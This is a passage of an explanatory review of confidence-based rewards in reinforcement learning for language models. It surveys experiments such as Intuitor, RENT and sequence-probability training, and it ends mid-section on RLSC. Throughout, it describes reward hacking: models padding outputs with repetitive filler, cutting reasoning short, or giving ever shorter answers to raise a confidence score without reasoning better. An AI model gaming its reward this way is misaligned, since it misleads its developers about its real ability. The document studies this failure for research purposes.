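# How language models raise a confidence reward without reasoning better

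## How a model's confidence becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from comparing the answer with a known final answer or running the program through a set of tests. Since 2025, several research groups have instead computed the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, assuming that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. Such a score is called a *confidence reward*.

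A model can become more confident without giving more correct answers. It can pad its output with predictable text, cut its reasoning short, or switch to an easier problem than the one in the prompt. Raising a reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure is called *reward exploitation*, or reward hacking. The evidence on confidence rewards comes from open models of about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which researchers trained on mathematics and code in 2025 and 2026. This evidence doesn't establish whether much larger systems would behave the same way.

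### Confidence in probabilities and confidence in words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model draws the next token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A prediction is confident when nearly all the probability is on one token, and uncertain when the distribution is flat. The model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens, is called the *policy*, and one complete output for a prompt is called a *response*.

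These numbers can be obtained without asking the model anything, unlike the confidence it expresses in a sentence such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. It is an open question which of the two is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with how one measures calibration, even when the answers stay the same.

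Confidence rewards use only the token probabilities, so a response full of "I'm not sure" can score very well if those words were easy to predict.

### Why confidence might stand in for correctness

The case for confidence rewards rests partly on how models are first trained. Next-token prediction penalises a model when its probabilities stray from the real frequencies of words, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this makes base models (those with no further tuning) calibrated about the meaning of their answers too. It also reports that this calibration breaks down after reinforcement learning for instruction-following, and when models reason step by step. This complicates the case, because confidence rewards normally apply to step-by-step reasoning and training with them is itself reinforcement learning.

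A reward only has to rank right responses above wrong ones, though, which doesn't require calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Raising the temperature flattens a distribution without reordering it, so the fine-tuning had probably preserved much of the ranking.

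Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) give more direct evidence in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard competition mathematics and scored each for what they called self-certainty. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the score was not a reliable test of any single response. Self-certainty also helped in picking one response out of many, though it worked less well than choosing the most common answer. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 47.9% when taking the first usable answer, 52.7% when selecting by self-certainty, and 56.2% with a majority vote.

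Kang and colleagues also observed that self-certainty hardly varied with response length, and they inferred that models could not inflate it with long, meaningless reasoning. Their data can't show that this holds during training, because the responses came from a model that had not been trained on the score. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and it may find outputs that were rare or absent in the original sample.

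Confidence is appealing as a reward mostly for practical reasons. It takes almost no extra work to obtain, since the model already produces the probabilities. Gold answers in mathematics require expert labour, and test suites for code require labour and a safe place to run the programs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels get harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a training method based on this idea that uses self-certainty as its only reward.

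### Four formulas

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $|V|$ is its size, $p_t$ is the next-token distribution at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token drawn there, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Logarithms are natural.

*Self-certainty* is the average distance of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide:

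$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p(v)$$

*Negative mean token entropy* uses the entropy $H$, the standard measure of a distribution's spread, with a minus sign so that confident predictions score higher:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v\in V}p(v)\log p(v)$$

*Mean log-probability*, which several papers call trajectory-level entropy, looks only at the tokens drawn:

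$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

*Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of those tokens and does not average:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens might generate a two-token response. At position 1 it assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and at position 2 it spreads the probability more widely. Both times, it happens to sample the most likely token.

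| Position | Probabilities | Divergence from uniform | Entropy | Log-probability of the token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.075 | 0.168 | −0.030 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.122 | 1.280 | −0.916 |
| Mean | | 1.098 | 0.724 | −0.473 |

The first divergence is −1.386 − ¼(−0.030 − 3 × 4.605) = 2.075, where 1.386 is the logarithm of 4. The response has a self-certainty of 1.098, a negative mean entropy of −0.724, a mean log-probability of −0.473 and a sequence probability of 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.388. If the model had sampled the token with probability 0.10 at position 2 instead, the mean log-probability would drop to −1.167 and the sequence probability to 0.097. Self-certainty and entropy would not change, because they depend on the whole distribution, not on the sampled token.

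Self-certainty can also be higher when the model is split evenly between two tokens than when it is nearly certain of one. Suppose the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001. The entropy is 0.708, well above the 0.168 of position 1, which correctly indicates less confidence. But self-certainty, the divergence from uniform, is 2.415, which is higher than at position 1. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly measures how thoroughly the model excludes the unlikely ones. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all are unlikely at any given position.

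Several papers misprint these formulas. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expands the divergence with both signs reversed, which gives a quantity that falls as the model becomes more confident. He and colleagues print +log|V| in an appendix table where the constant should be negative, but this is harmless because, as they note, a constant doesn't affect training. Zhao and colleagues omit a minus sign from the entropy reward in an appendix. As printed, the formula would reward uncertainty, but the surrounding text makes clear that they meant the opposite.

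### One update, step by step

Intuitor replaces the reward in an existing algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO reinforces a response according to how its reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, each update used 128 mathematics problems, and the policy sampled seven responses to each.

Next comes the scoring. The *scorer* is the copy of the model whose probabilities supply the reward. In Intuitor it is the current policy, and so it changes with every update: an *online scorer*. A *frozen scorer* stays fixed at the starting model throughout training, and in a side experiment the policy learned to exploit one. If $u_i$ is the self-certainty of response $i$, its advantage is

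$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the responses to that prompt. The update then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by moving a token's probability.

In a small example group of four responses, the self-certainty scores are 17, 19, 21 and 23, and the responses scoring 19 and 23 are correct. A correctness reward would give 0, 1, 0 and 1, which become advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. The confidence reward gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. It rightly discourages the response scoring 17 and encourages the one scoring 23, but it also discourages the correct response scoring 19 and encourages the wrong one scoring 21. Training on confidence can work as long as such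 errors stay in the minority.

GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other, so it reinforces some response whenever their scores differ. If every response is wrong, a correctness reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A confidence reward still gives them different scores, so GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring response even though it is wrong.

The last ingredient is the *KL penalty*, a term with weight β that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. Without the details of GRPO, the goal is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between policy and reference. The main text of the Intuitor paper gives β as 0.005 and an appendix table gives 0.0005. The paper's comparison of penalty strengths lists the headline scores under 0.005, so that is probably the right figure. (The stated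 learning rates also differ by a factor of ten.)

For this kind of objective the best possible policy has a known form, which He and colleagues use to analyse rewards that come from the model itself:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(r(y)/\beta\right)$$

If the reward $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the response's sequence probability under the reference model, the right-hand side simplifies to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 1 the formula squares these, giving 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At β = 0.005 the exponent is 201, and the likelier response gets practically all the probability. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the reward still amplifies what the model already favoured. He and colleagues call this sharpening, which helps if the favoured response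 was right but hurts if it was wrong.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the gains papers report in mathematics and code from such rewards come from drawing out abilities the base model already had.

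### Why Intuitor drew interest

The results still looked good. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, once with gold answers and once with self-certainty alone. The table gives the share of problems solved on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and GSM8K), on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes programs, and on CRUXEval-O, where it predicts the output of a given program.

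| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.544 | 0.673 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| Intuitor | 0.612 | 0.792 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

Training with Intuitor raised the model's MATH500 score from 0.544 to 0.612 without gold answers, about three quarters of the improvement that GRPO produced with them. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Zhao and colleagues write that Intuitor "matches" GRPO in mathematics. In this experiment it solved twelve fewer of the 500 problems than GRPO, but it scored higher on the programming benchmarks, which were not part of the training. Larger models gave similar results after the researchers changed the prompt and some training settings to keep the runs stable. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.750 on MATH500 with either reward, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.770 with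 Intuitor and 0.758 with gold answers.

Some of the gain, however, came from producing more coherent output. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9% of MATH500 before training and 53% after it, but it initially produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, and much of what it learned was to stop doing this. The runs were also short. The 3B model received 58 updates, roughly one pass through the data, and by the tenth it scored 0.618, slightly above its final score. The experiment shows a fast early gain followed by a plateau, but it doesn't show what would happen in a much longer run.

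It is also unclear how well confidence tracks correctness after training. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong responses better in the Intuitor policy than in the one trained on gold answers. Jin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, made the same comparison on programming problems and found the opposite. Training on self-certainty raised it for right and wrong solutions alike and narrowed the gap between them. They used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained it for 105 updates, and applied no KL penalty. Any of these differences, or the switch from math to programming, could explain the disagreement.

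### The averaging rule

Three of the four formulas are averages over tokens, and averages respond to editing in a predictable way. Suppose that a response has $T$ tokens and an average score of $R$. Add a passage of $k$ tokens whose own average is $m$. The new score is $(TR + km)/(T + k)$, and the change is

$$\frac{k\,(m - R)}{T + k}$$

which is positive exactly when $m$ exceeds $R$. Deleting a passage of $k$ tokens from the response changes the score by

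$$\frac{k\,(R - m)}{T - k}$$

which is positive exactly when $m$ is below $R$. So adding a passage raises the reward if the passage is more confident than the response so far, and deleting one raises it if the passage is less confident than the response as a whole. If 200 tokens average 20, then 50 more tokens averaging 30 lift the score to 22, and cutting 50 tokens that average 12 lifts it to 22.7. Correctness appears nowhere in the calculation.

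This rule comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. It shows which edits raise the reward, but not whether those edits will appear in the policy's own samples, as they must before GRPO can reinforce them. The rule also assumes that the remaining tokens keep their scores. That holds exactly for text added to or cut from the end, because a token's probability depends only on what comes before it. An edit in the middle changes the context for every later token, so those tokens need new scores.

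When the score is sequence probability, each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so adding text at the end can never raise it.

When the reward is an average of the model's confidence, the model can exploit it in three ways. Filler raises the average because a phrase that the model has already repeated several times is easy to predict, so its confidence there is above the average for the earlier reasoning. Truncation raises the average when it removes hesitant passages, where the model was working something out and its confidence was below average. Substitution both adds high-confidence text and removes low-confidence text, by replacing the hesitant solution of a hard problem with the confident solution of an easy one.

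## Repetitive filler under averaged rewards

### Why repeated text is easy to predict

The simplest filler is repetition, because each copy of a phrase in the text is further evidence that another will follow. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documented this effect in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with fewer than a billion parameters. The probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, which the paper describes as a positive feedback loop. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, whatever their length, and even for phrases sampled at random.

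They also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several sampling rules and checked how often a passage ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. They report the perplexity of each kind of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so it converts directly into one of the confidence rewards.

| Text | Perplexity | Mean log-probability | Passages ending in a loop |
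|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Sampled at temperature 1 | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |
| Sampled at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | −2.33 | 0.66% |
| Most likely token every time | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |

If the reward were mean log-probability under GPT-2, the text in the bottom row would easily outscore human writing, even though nearly three quarters of its passages end in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text scores lower because people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing repeatedly turns to less predictable words.

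The middle rows matter more for training, because training uses sampled text. Sampled text rarely loops, but it doesn't take many loops for training to start reinforcing them. Zhao and colleagues sampled 896 responses per update at temperature 0.9. At GPT-2's rate of 0.66%, about six of them would end in a loop. The rate could be quite different for a modern model on mathematics problems, and far higher for a base model that already struggles with the prompt format.

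### What a loop does to the average

Suppose a response contains 100 tokens of reasoning with a mean entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 100 tokens at a mean entropy of 0.01. The new average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 0.01}{200} = 0.255$$

The reward, the negative of this average entropy, has risen from −0.5 to −0.255 without any new reasoning. If the loop continues to 3,072 tokens, the limit in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average entropy drops to 0.026 and the reward rises to −0.026, close to its maximum of zero.

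GRPO can turn even a small lead into a strong push. In a group of seven responses where six score −0.5 and the looping one scores −0.255, the looping response gets an advantage of +2.45 and the others get −0.41 each. The advantages would be exactly the same if the looping response had scored −0.49, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. (In practice the other six scores also vary, and the loop has to stand out from that variation.)

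The incentive to add filler comes entirely from dividing by length. If the reward were the negative *sum* of the token entropies, adding the loop would lower it from −50 to −51.

### Intuitor's runs with other rewards

Zhao and colleagues expected an entropy reward to drive a weak base model into repetition it couldn't recover from. To test this, they chose Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose output was already repetitive, and trained it on the MATH dataset using GRPO, with negative mean token entropy as the reward. The repetition got worse, and after a few updates the model produced the same character whatever the prompt. Rewarding self-certainty had the opposite effect on the same model.

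Qwen2.5-3B was strong enough to avoid an early collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained it twice under identical settings, once with the entropy reward and once with self-certainty. Each run made two passes through the data, about 117 updates. Both runs reached similar peak accuracy. The self-certainty run then stayed near its peak, while the entropy run's accuracy declined steadily and its responses tended to get longer.

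They also tried mean log-probability on the 1.5B model. The policy again shifted towards longer responses, which scored better, and training soon became unstable. Without the division by length, log-probability instead pushed a model towards very short answers.

When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a random reward of 0 or 1 for each response, its performance also degraded severely. Their training setup could therefore ruin a model even when the reward offered nothing to exploit, so a fall in accuracy isn't enough to show reward exploitation. The form of the failures is better evidence. The 1.5B model ended in pure repetition under the entropy reward, as expected from the arithmetic. For the 3B model, Zhao and colleagues report longer responses but don't say how much of the added text was repetition.

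The settings may also have favoured self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained with the entropy reward using the configuration they used for Intuitor, and a different learning rate or temperature might have kept training stable for longer.

### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues addressed this objection by tuning the settings separately for each reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with five rewards. Four were the confidence rewards defined earlier: self-certainty, negative mean token entropy, mean log-probability and sequence probability. The fifth was majority voting, which gives 1 to every response whose final answer is the most common in its group and 0 to the rest.

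By default, each update used 64 problems with eight responses each, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. Responses could be up to 7,168 tokens long, and one pass through the data took roughly 250 updates. For each reward, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. They measured accuracy on three sets of American school math competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 sampled solutions to each problem.

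During training they tracked three further quantities:

- *Actor entropy* is the policy's token entropy.
- *Mean response length* shows whether the policy is adding or removing text.
- *Label accuracy*, for a confidence reward, is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring response is correct. For majority voting it is the share on which the most common answer is correct.

Label accuracy is the most useful of these, because it tests directly whether confidence still goes with correctness.

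Under the token entropy and mean log-probability rewards, entropy fell because the model padded its responses with repetitive text. Under sequence probability, the model also became more confident, but its answers became too short. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly, keeping label accuracy and test scores higher than the other rewards did. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data, though He and colleagues argue from longer runs that rewards of this kind eventually fail too.

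This agrees with the Intuitor runs on the main point, even though He and colleagues used a newer model, a different dataset and separate tuning. Mean log-probability and mean token entropy are different formulas, but both reward predictable filler. The comparison is less useful for judging the amount of filler, because none of the three tracked quantities measures how often phrases repeat.

He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards brevity under sequence probability. It would, but the suggestion is odd because mean log-probability is one of the two rewards under which outputs collapsed into repetition in the same experiment.

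### Two papers that reported gains

Entropy rewards had looked much better in two papers from May 2025. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as its only reward, a method they call EM-RL. They report that it did as well as or better than training with GRPO and RLOO (a related reinforcement learning algorithm) on 60,000 labelled examples. They also lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions as it generated answers, without training it, and it then did at least as well as GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. An improvement that needs no training can't come from newly learned reasoning, so this result supports the view that lower entropy draws out abilities the model already has.

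The abstract doesn't give the length of the EM-RL runs or mention repetition, although He and colleagues cite the paper among several that warn of reward hacking and collapse. It is also unclear whether EM-RL rewarded filler, because He and colleagues list its reward as an average over tokens, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as a negative sum. If it was a sum, extra tokens could only lower the reward, and EM-RL's success would be little evidence about how the averaged version behaves.

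Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an averaged reward, negative mean token entropy, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, optimizes this reward with GRPO. They tested it on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, training each model separately on each of five benchmarks. On four of them, including MATH500, they trained on the test questions without using the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training questions.

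They also trained each model with a reward for putting the answer in the required format, to check whether RENT was only teaching formatting. The table gives accuracy before training, after training on format alone, and after training on entropy.

| Model | GSM8K before | Format | Entropy | MATH500 before | Format | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.381 | 0.393 | 0.492 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.168 |
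| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.834 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

On MATH500, the entropy reward improved every model by two to seven percentage points and beat the format reward each time. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 0.110 to 0.270. On GSM8K, where the test questions were new to the model, the picture is weaker. Only Mistral improved by more than about one point, and in three of the six cases the format reward did slightly better. (Most of these models already scored above 0.85 on GSM8K, which left little room.)

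Prabhudesai and colleagues say that a model trained with RENT doesn't just learn formatting or collapse into some other form of reward hacking. Their evidence is two sample solutions, one from GSM8K and one from AIME, and curves in which accuracy and confidence rise together. But they warn that calibration errors "can cause RENT to fail catastrophically".

Before training, they also measured which tokens' entropy best predicted a correct answer, and found the strongest correlation towards the end of the response. Rewarding confidence only there would be even easier to exploit, because appended filler also sits at the end. In the example above, a reward computed on the last 100 tokens would jump from −0.5 to −0.01.

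### How far short training explains the difference

These successes might come from runs that stopped before the decline. Zhao and colleagues' 3B run supports this, since the entropy reward matched self-certainty at its peak and fell behind only afterwards. The gain also requires very little training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, an ICML paper, reports substantial improvements in mathematics, logic and coding from a single unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. Its researchers pretrained their own seven-billion-parameter model on decontaminated data, to rule out that the test problems were in its training data.

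But training length can't explain the 1.5B result. The base Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed after a few updates, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues improved the instruction-tuned version with the same reward. The starting model is the likelier cause. The base model already produced a lot of repetitive text for GRPO to reinforce, and it scored 9% on MATH500 before training, against 55% for the instruction-tuned version.

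RENT's training was probably gentler as well. It used a learning rate of 1e-6, a third of the rate Zhao and colleagues list for their small models, and a KL penalty of 0.001. Random rewards give a rough comparison of the two setups. They severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 0.502 to 0.528 in RENT's. In a setup where a random reward does no harm, a flawed one may take much longer to do any. But a low learning rate isn't enough to prevent collapse over a longer run. He and colleagues used the same rate as RENT, and their entropy runs still collapsed.

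The small training sets may have helped too. Apart from GSM8K, RENT's training sets had between 30 and 500 problems each. He et al. found that rewards from the model itself are safer on small datasets, where they shift the policy less broadly.

Short training is therefore a plausible explanation for the stronger models, but nobody has tested it on RENT. In their settings, Prabhudesai and colleagues list batch sizes but not the number of updates or passes, so it is hard to say how far their runs were from a possible decline. Continuing one of those runs for several hundred more updates while counting repeated phrases would answer much of the question.

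### Why self-certainty resisted repetition better

Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so the averaging rule applies to it too. Yet it was the more stable reward in both Zhao and colleagues' experiments and He and colleagues'. (Stability isn't the same as higher accuracy. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RENT averaged 0.577 over five benchmarks and Intuitor 0.555, with more than half of the difference coming from AIME.)

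Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that self-certainty is less biased towards long text than entropy, a claim they base partly on Kang and colleagues' work on finished responses. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, training with self-certainty made Qwen2.5-3B's responses considerably longer than training with gold answers did, although accuracy also rose. The other explanation is that entropy is a weaker signal of confidence. Entropy did worse in their two-epoch comparison, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

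He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is less aggressive because it compares each prediction with a uniform distribution. For this to be true, self-certainty must rank the responses differently, not just vary less, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. He and colleagues allow for this in their theoretical analysis, where they acknowledge that a more probable response needn't have higher self-certainty.

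A small calculation for a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens shows how the rankings could differ on filler. At a repeated token, the model gives the expected continuation a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 999 tokens. Where the reasoning could continue in two ways, it splits 0.999 equally between two tokens and spreads the remaining 0.001 over the other 998.

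| Position | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 0.125 | 4.59 |
| Choice between two tokens | 0.707 | 6.88 |

The entropy reward gives a higher score to the repeated token, while self-certainty gives a higher score to the choice between two continuations, as it did to the even split in the earlier four-token example. If real loops scored like the repeated token here, they would lower the average self-certainty and GRPO would discourage them. Computing both scores on the repetitive responses from the entropy runs would show whether they do.

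Prabhudesai and colleagues call self-certainty mode-seeking and entropy mode-covering. These terms normally describe how a model approximates a target distribution with several peaks, which depends on the direction of the divergence. Here both rewards push the model away from a uniform distribution, which has no peaks, so the terms explain little about repetition.

He and colleagues tested how sensitive each reward was to the training settings. Training collapsed sooner under the two entropy-type rewards when they used smaller batches within an update, which make the scores more out of date, or sampled 16 or more responses per problem. Smaller batches hardly affected self-certainty, and it stayed stable with more responses. They attribute this to self-certainty comparing distributions of logits instead of explicit probabilities. They didn't test that explanation, and it is doubtful, because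 entropy comes from the same logits through the same softmax.

Their results also fit a less favorable explanation. In the test with different numbers of responses, training on self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved the model much. A reward that only loosely matches the model's existing preferences might change the policy slowly, which would delay both the gains and the damage.

Models trained to raise self-certainty can also become repetitive. Zhao and colleagues report that this can happen when an Intuitor model trains on confusing data, such as incomplete questions, though it usually recovers once training resumes on cleaner problems. They also tried raising self-certainty directly through its gradient, without GRPO's comparison between responses. Accuracy rose at first and then the model collapsed, so the stability they saw with GRPO depended on the training algorithm as well as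 the reward.

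## Ever shorter answers under a sequence-probability reward

Filler can't raise a response's sequence probability, but the multiplication that rules it out penalises useful reasoning too, so the reward favours short answers.

### What each token costs

If a model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response scores 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a 200-token response scores about 0.000035. The short response scores about 10,000 times higher, even though the model is equally confident at each step of both. The long response would need an average probability of about 0.995 per token to match that score.

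The product includes the probability of the end marker, which is usually low in the middle of a solution, so stopping there reduces the reward. In this example, though, stopping after 20 tokens still earns a higher reward than finishing the solution, even if the model gives the end marker a probability of just 0.0001.

Taking the logarithm turns the two scores into −1.03 and −10.26. The scale is different but the order is the same. The scale does affect how GRPO distributes its advantages, as in this group of four responses, all with 0.95 per token:

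| Tokens | Sequence probability | Advantage | Log-probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0059 | +1.73 | −5.13 | +1.34 |
| 150 | 0.00046 | −0.46 | −7.69 | +0.45 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | −0.63 | −10.26 | −0.45 |
| 250 | 0.0000027 | −0.64 | −12.82 | −1.34 |

When the reward is the raw probability, GRPO encourages only the shortest of the four responses and discourages the other three about equally. If the reward is its logarithm instead, the advantage falls steadily as responses get longer.

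Real responses also differ in confidence per token, so a longer one can sometimes score higher than a shorter one. This may be uncommon among long responses. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier findings that long responses of equal length tend to have similar log-probabilities, even when their text differs. If so, raw log-probability would rank long responses mostly by length. This is an inference from the paper's argument, which concerns a different reward, the probability of a known reference answer.

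### The case for sharpening

The rationale for this reward is that sharpening a model, or amplifying what it already favours, can improve it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. This gap can be stated precisely for sequence probability. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model and prompt. A model's best response may therefore be one it rarely samples, and training could make that response common.

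The reward in their theory is the log-probability of a response under the frozen base model. A model counts as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the response that is most likely under the base model. The definition doesn't require that response to be correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is useful.

The assumption can fail even for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 90% of the time, using 10,000 equally likely derivations, and otherwise gives the same short wrong answer. Each derivation has a probability of 0.00009, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.1. A majority vote would almost certainly pick the right answer, but full sharpening would make the model wrong every time. Long solutions are especially vulnerable because they can be worded in many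 ways.

Length doesn't appear as a separate issue in the theory, because it treats every response as having the same number of tokens. (One can pad a short response with end markers to make it fit, but the markers cost almost nothing, so the advantage of brevity remains.)

The experiments give the assumption some support. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability under the original model. Across seven models and six tasks, this always beat a single random sample, but not always greedy decoding, where the model takes the most likely token at each step.

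Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence that log-probability would work as a training reward, because it compares responses to different questions. Easy questions often have short solutions that the model gets right, which would produce the same pattern. GRPO only compares responses to the same question, as the selection experiment did.

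In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. One cause was a bias toward short responses, which appeared without any training. On GSM8K, selecting from the outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct favoured short responses that missed the benefits of step-by-step reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on their own most likely responses, chosen from 50 candidates per prompt. On MATH, accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral figure had an uncertainty of nearly six points. On GSM8K, Phi3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked promising combinations of model and task and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The candidates all came from the original model, so any shortening couldn't build up over successive rounds the way it can in reinforcement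 learning.

### Intuitor's run with raw log-probability

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, using the logarithm of sequence probability as the reward. Response length and accuracy both dropped rapidly. The researchers attribute these drops to the bias towards short completions, which they expect to be especially strong for long chains of reasoning.

The paper reports that completion length and "the reward" both decreased, although training was supposed to maximise the reward. Here "reward" probably means accuracy, which is the usual reward in GRPO, because the figure's caption names the two plotted quantities as accuracy and completion length. With shorter completions, the confidence reward could have fallen only if the remaining tokens had become much less probable. If a response halves in length, for example, its mean log-probability per token must become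 more than twice as negative before the total log-probability falls. That is possible in a model that is breaking down, but training encourages the opposite.

The fall in length is the better evidence of exploitation, because random rewards had also damaged this model in the same setup. The run doesn't exactly test Huang and colleagues' proposal, because it scored answers with the current policy instead of the frozen base model. But a product of token probabilities favours short text with either scorer, and He and colleagues also saw answers become too short when they rewarded sequence probability on a different model.

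### Why RLSC reported gains

The same kind of reward had looked much more promising in a paper from June 2025. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, introduced Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC). They began with majority voting and asked what objective would encourage agreement between samples directly. Their choice was the probability that two independent samples are identical:

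$$\sum_y p(y)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[p(y)\right]$$

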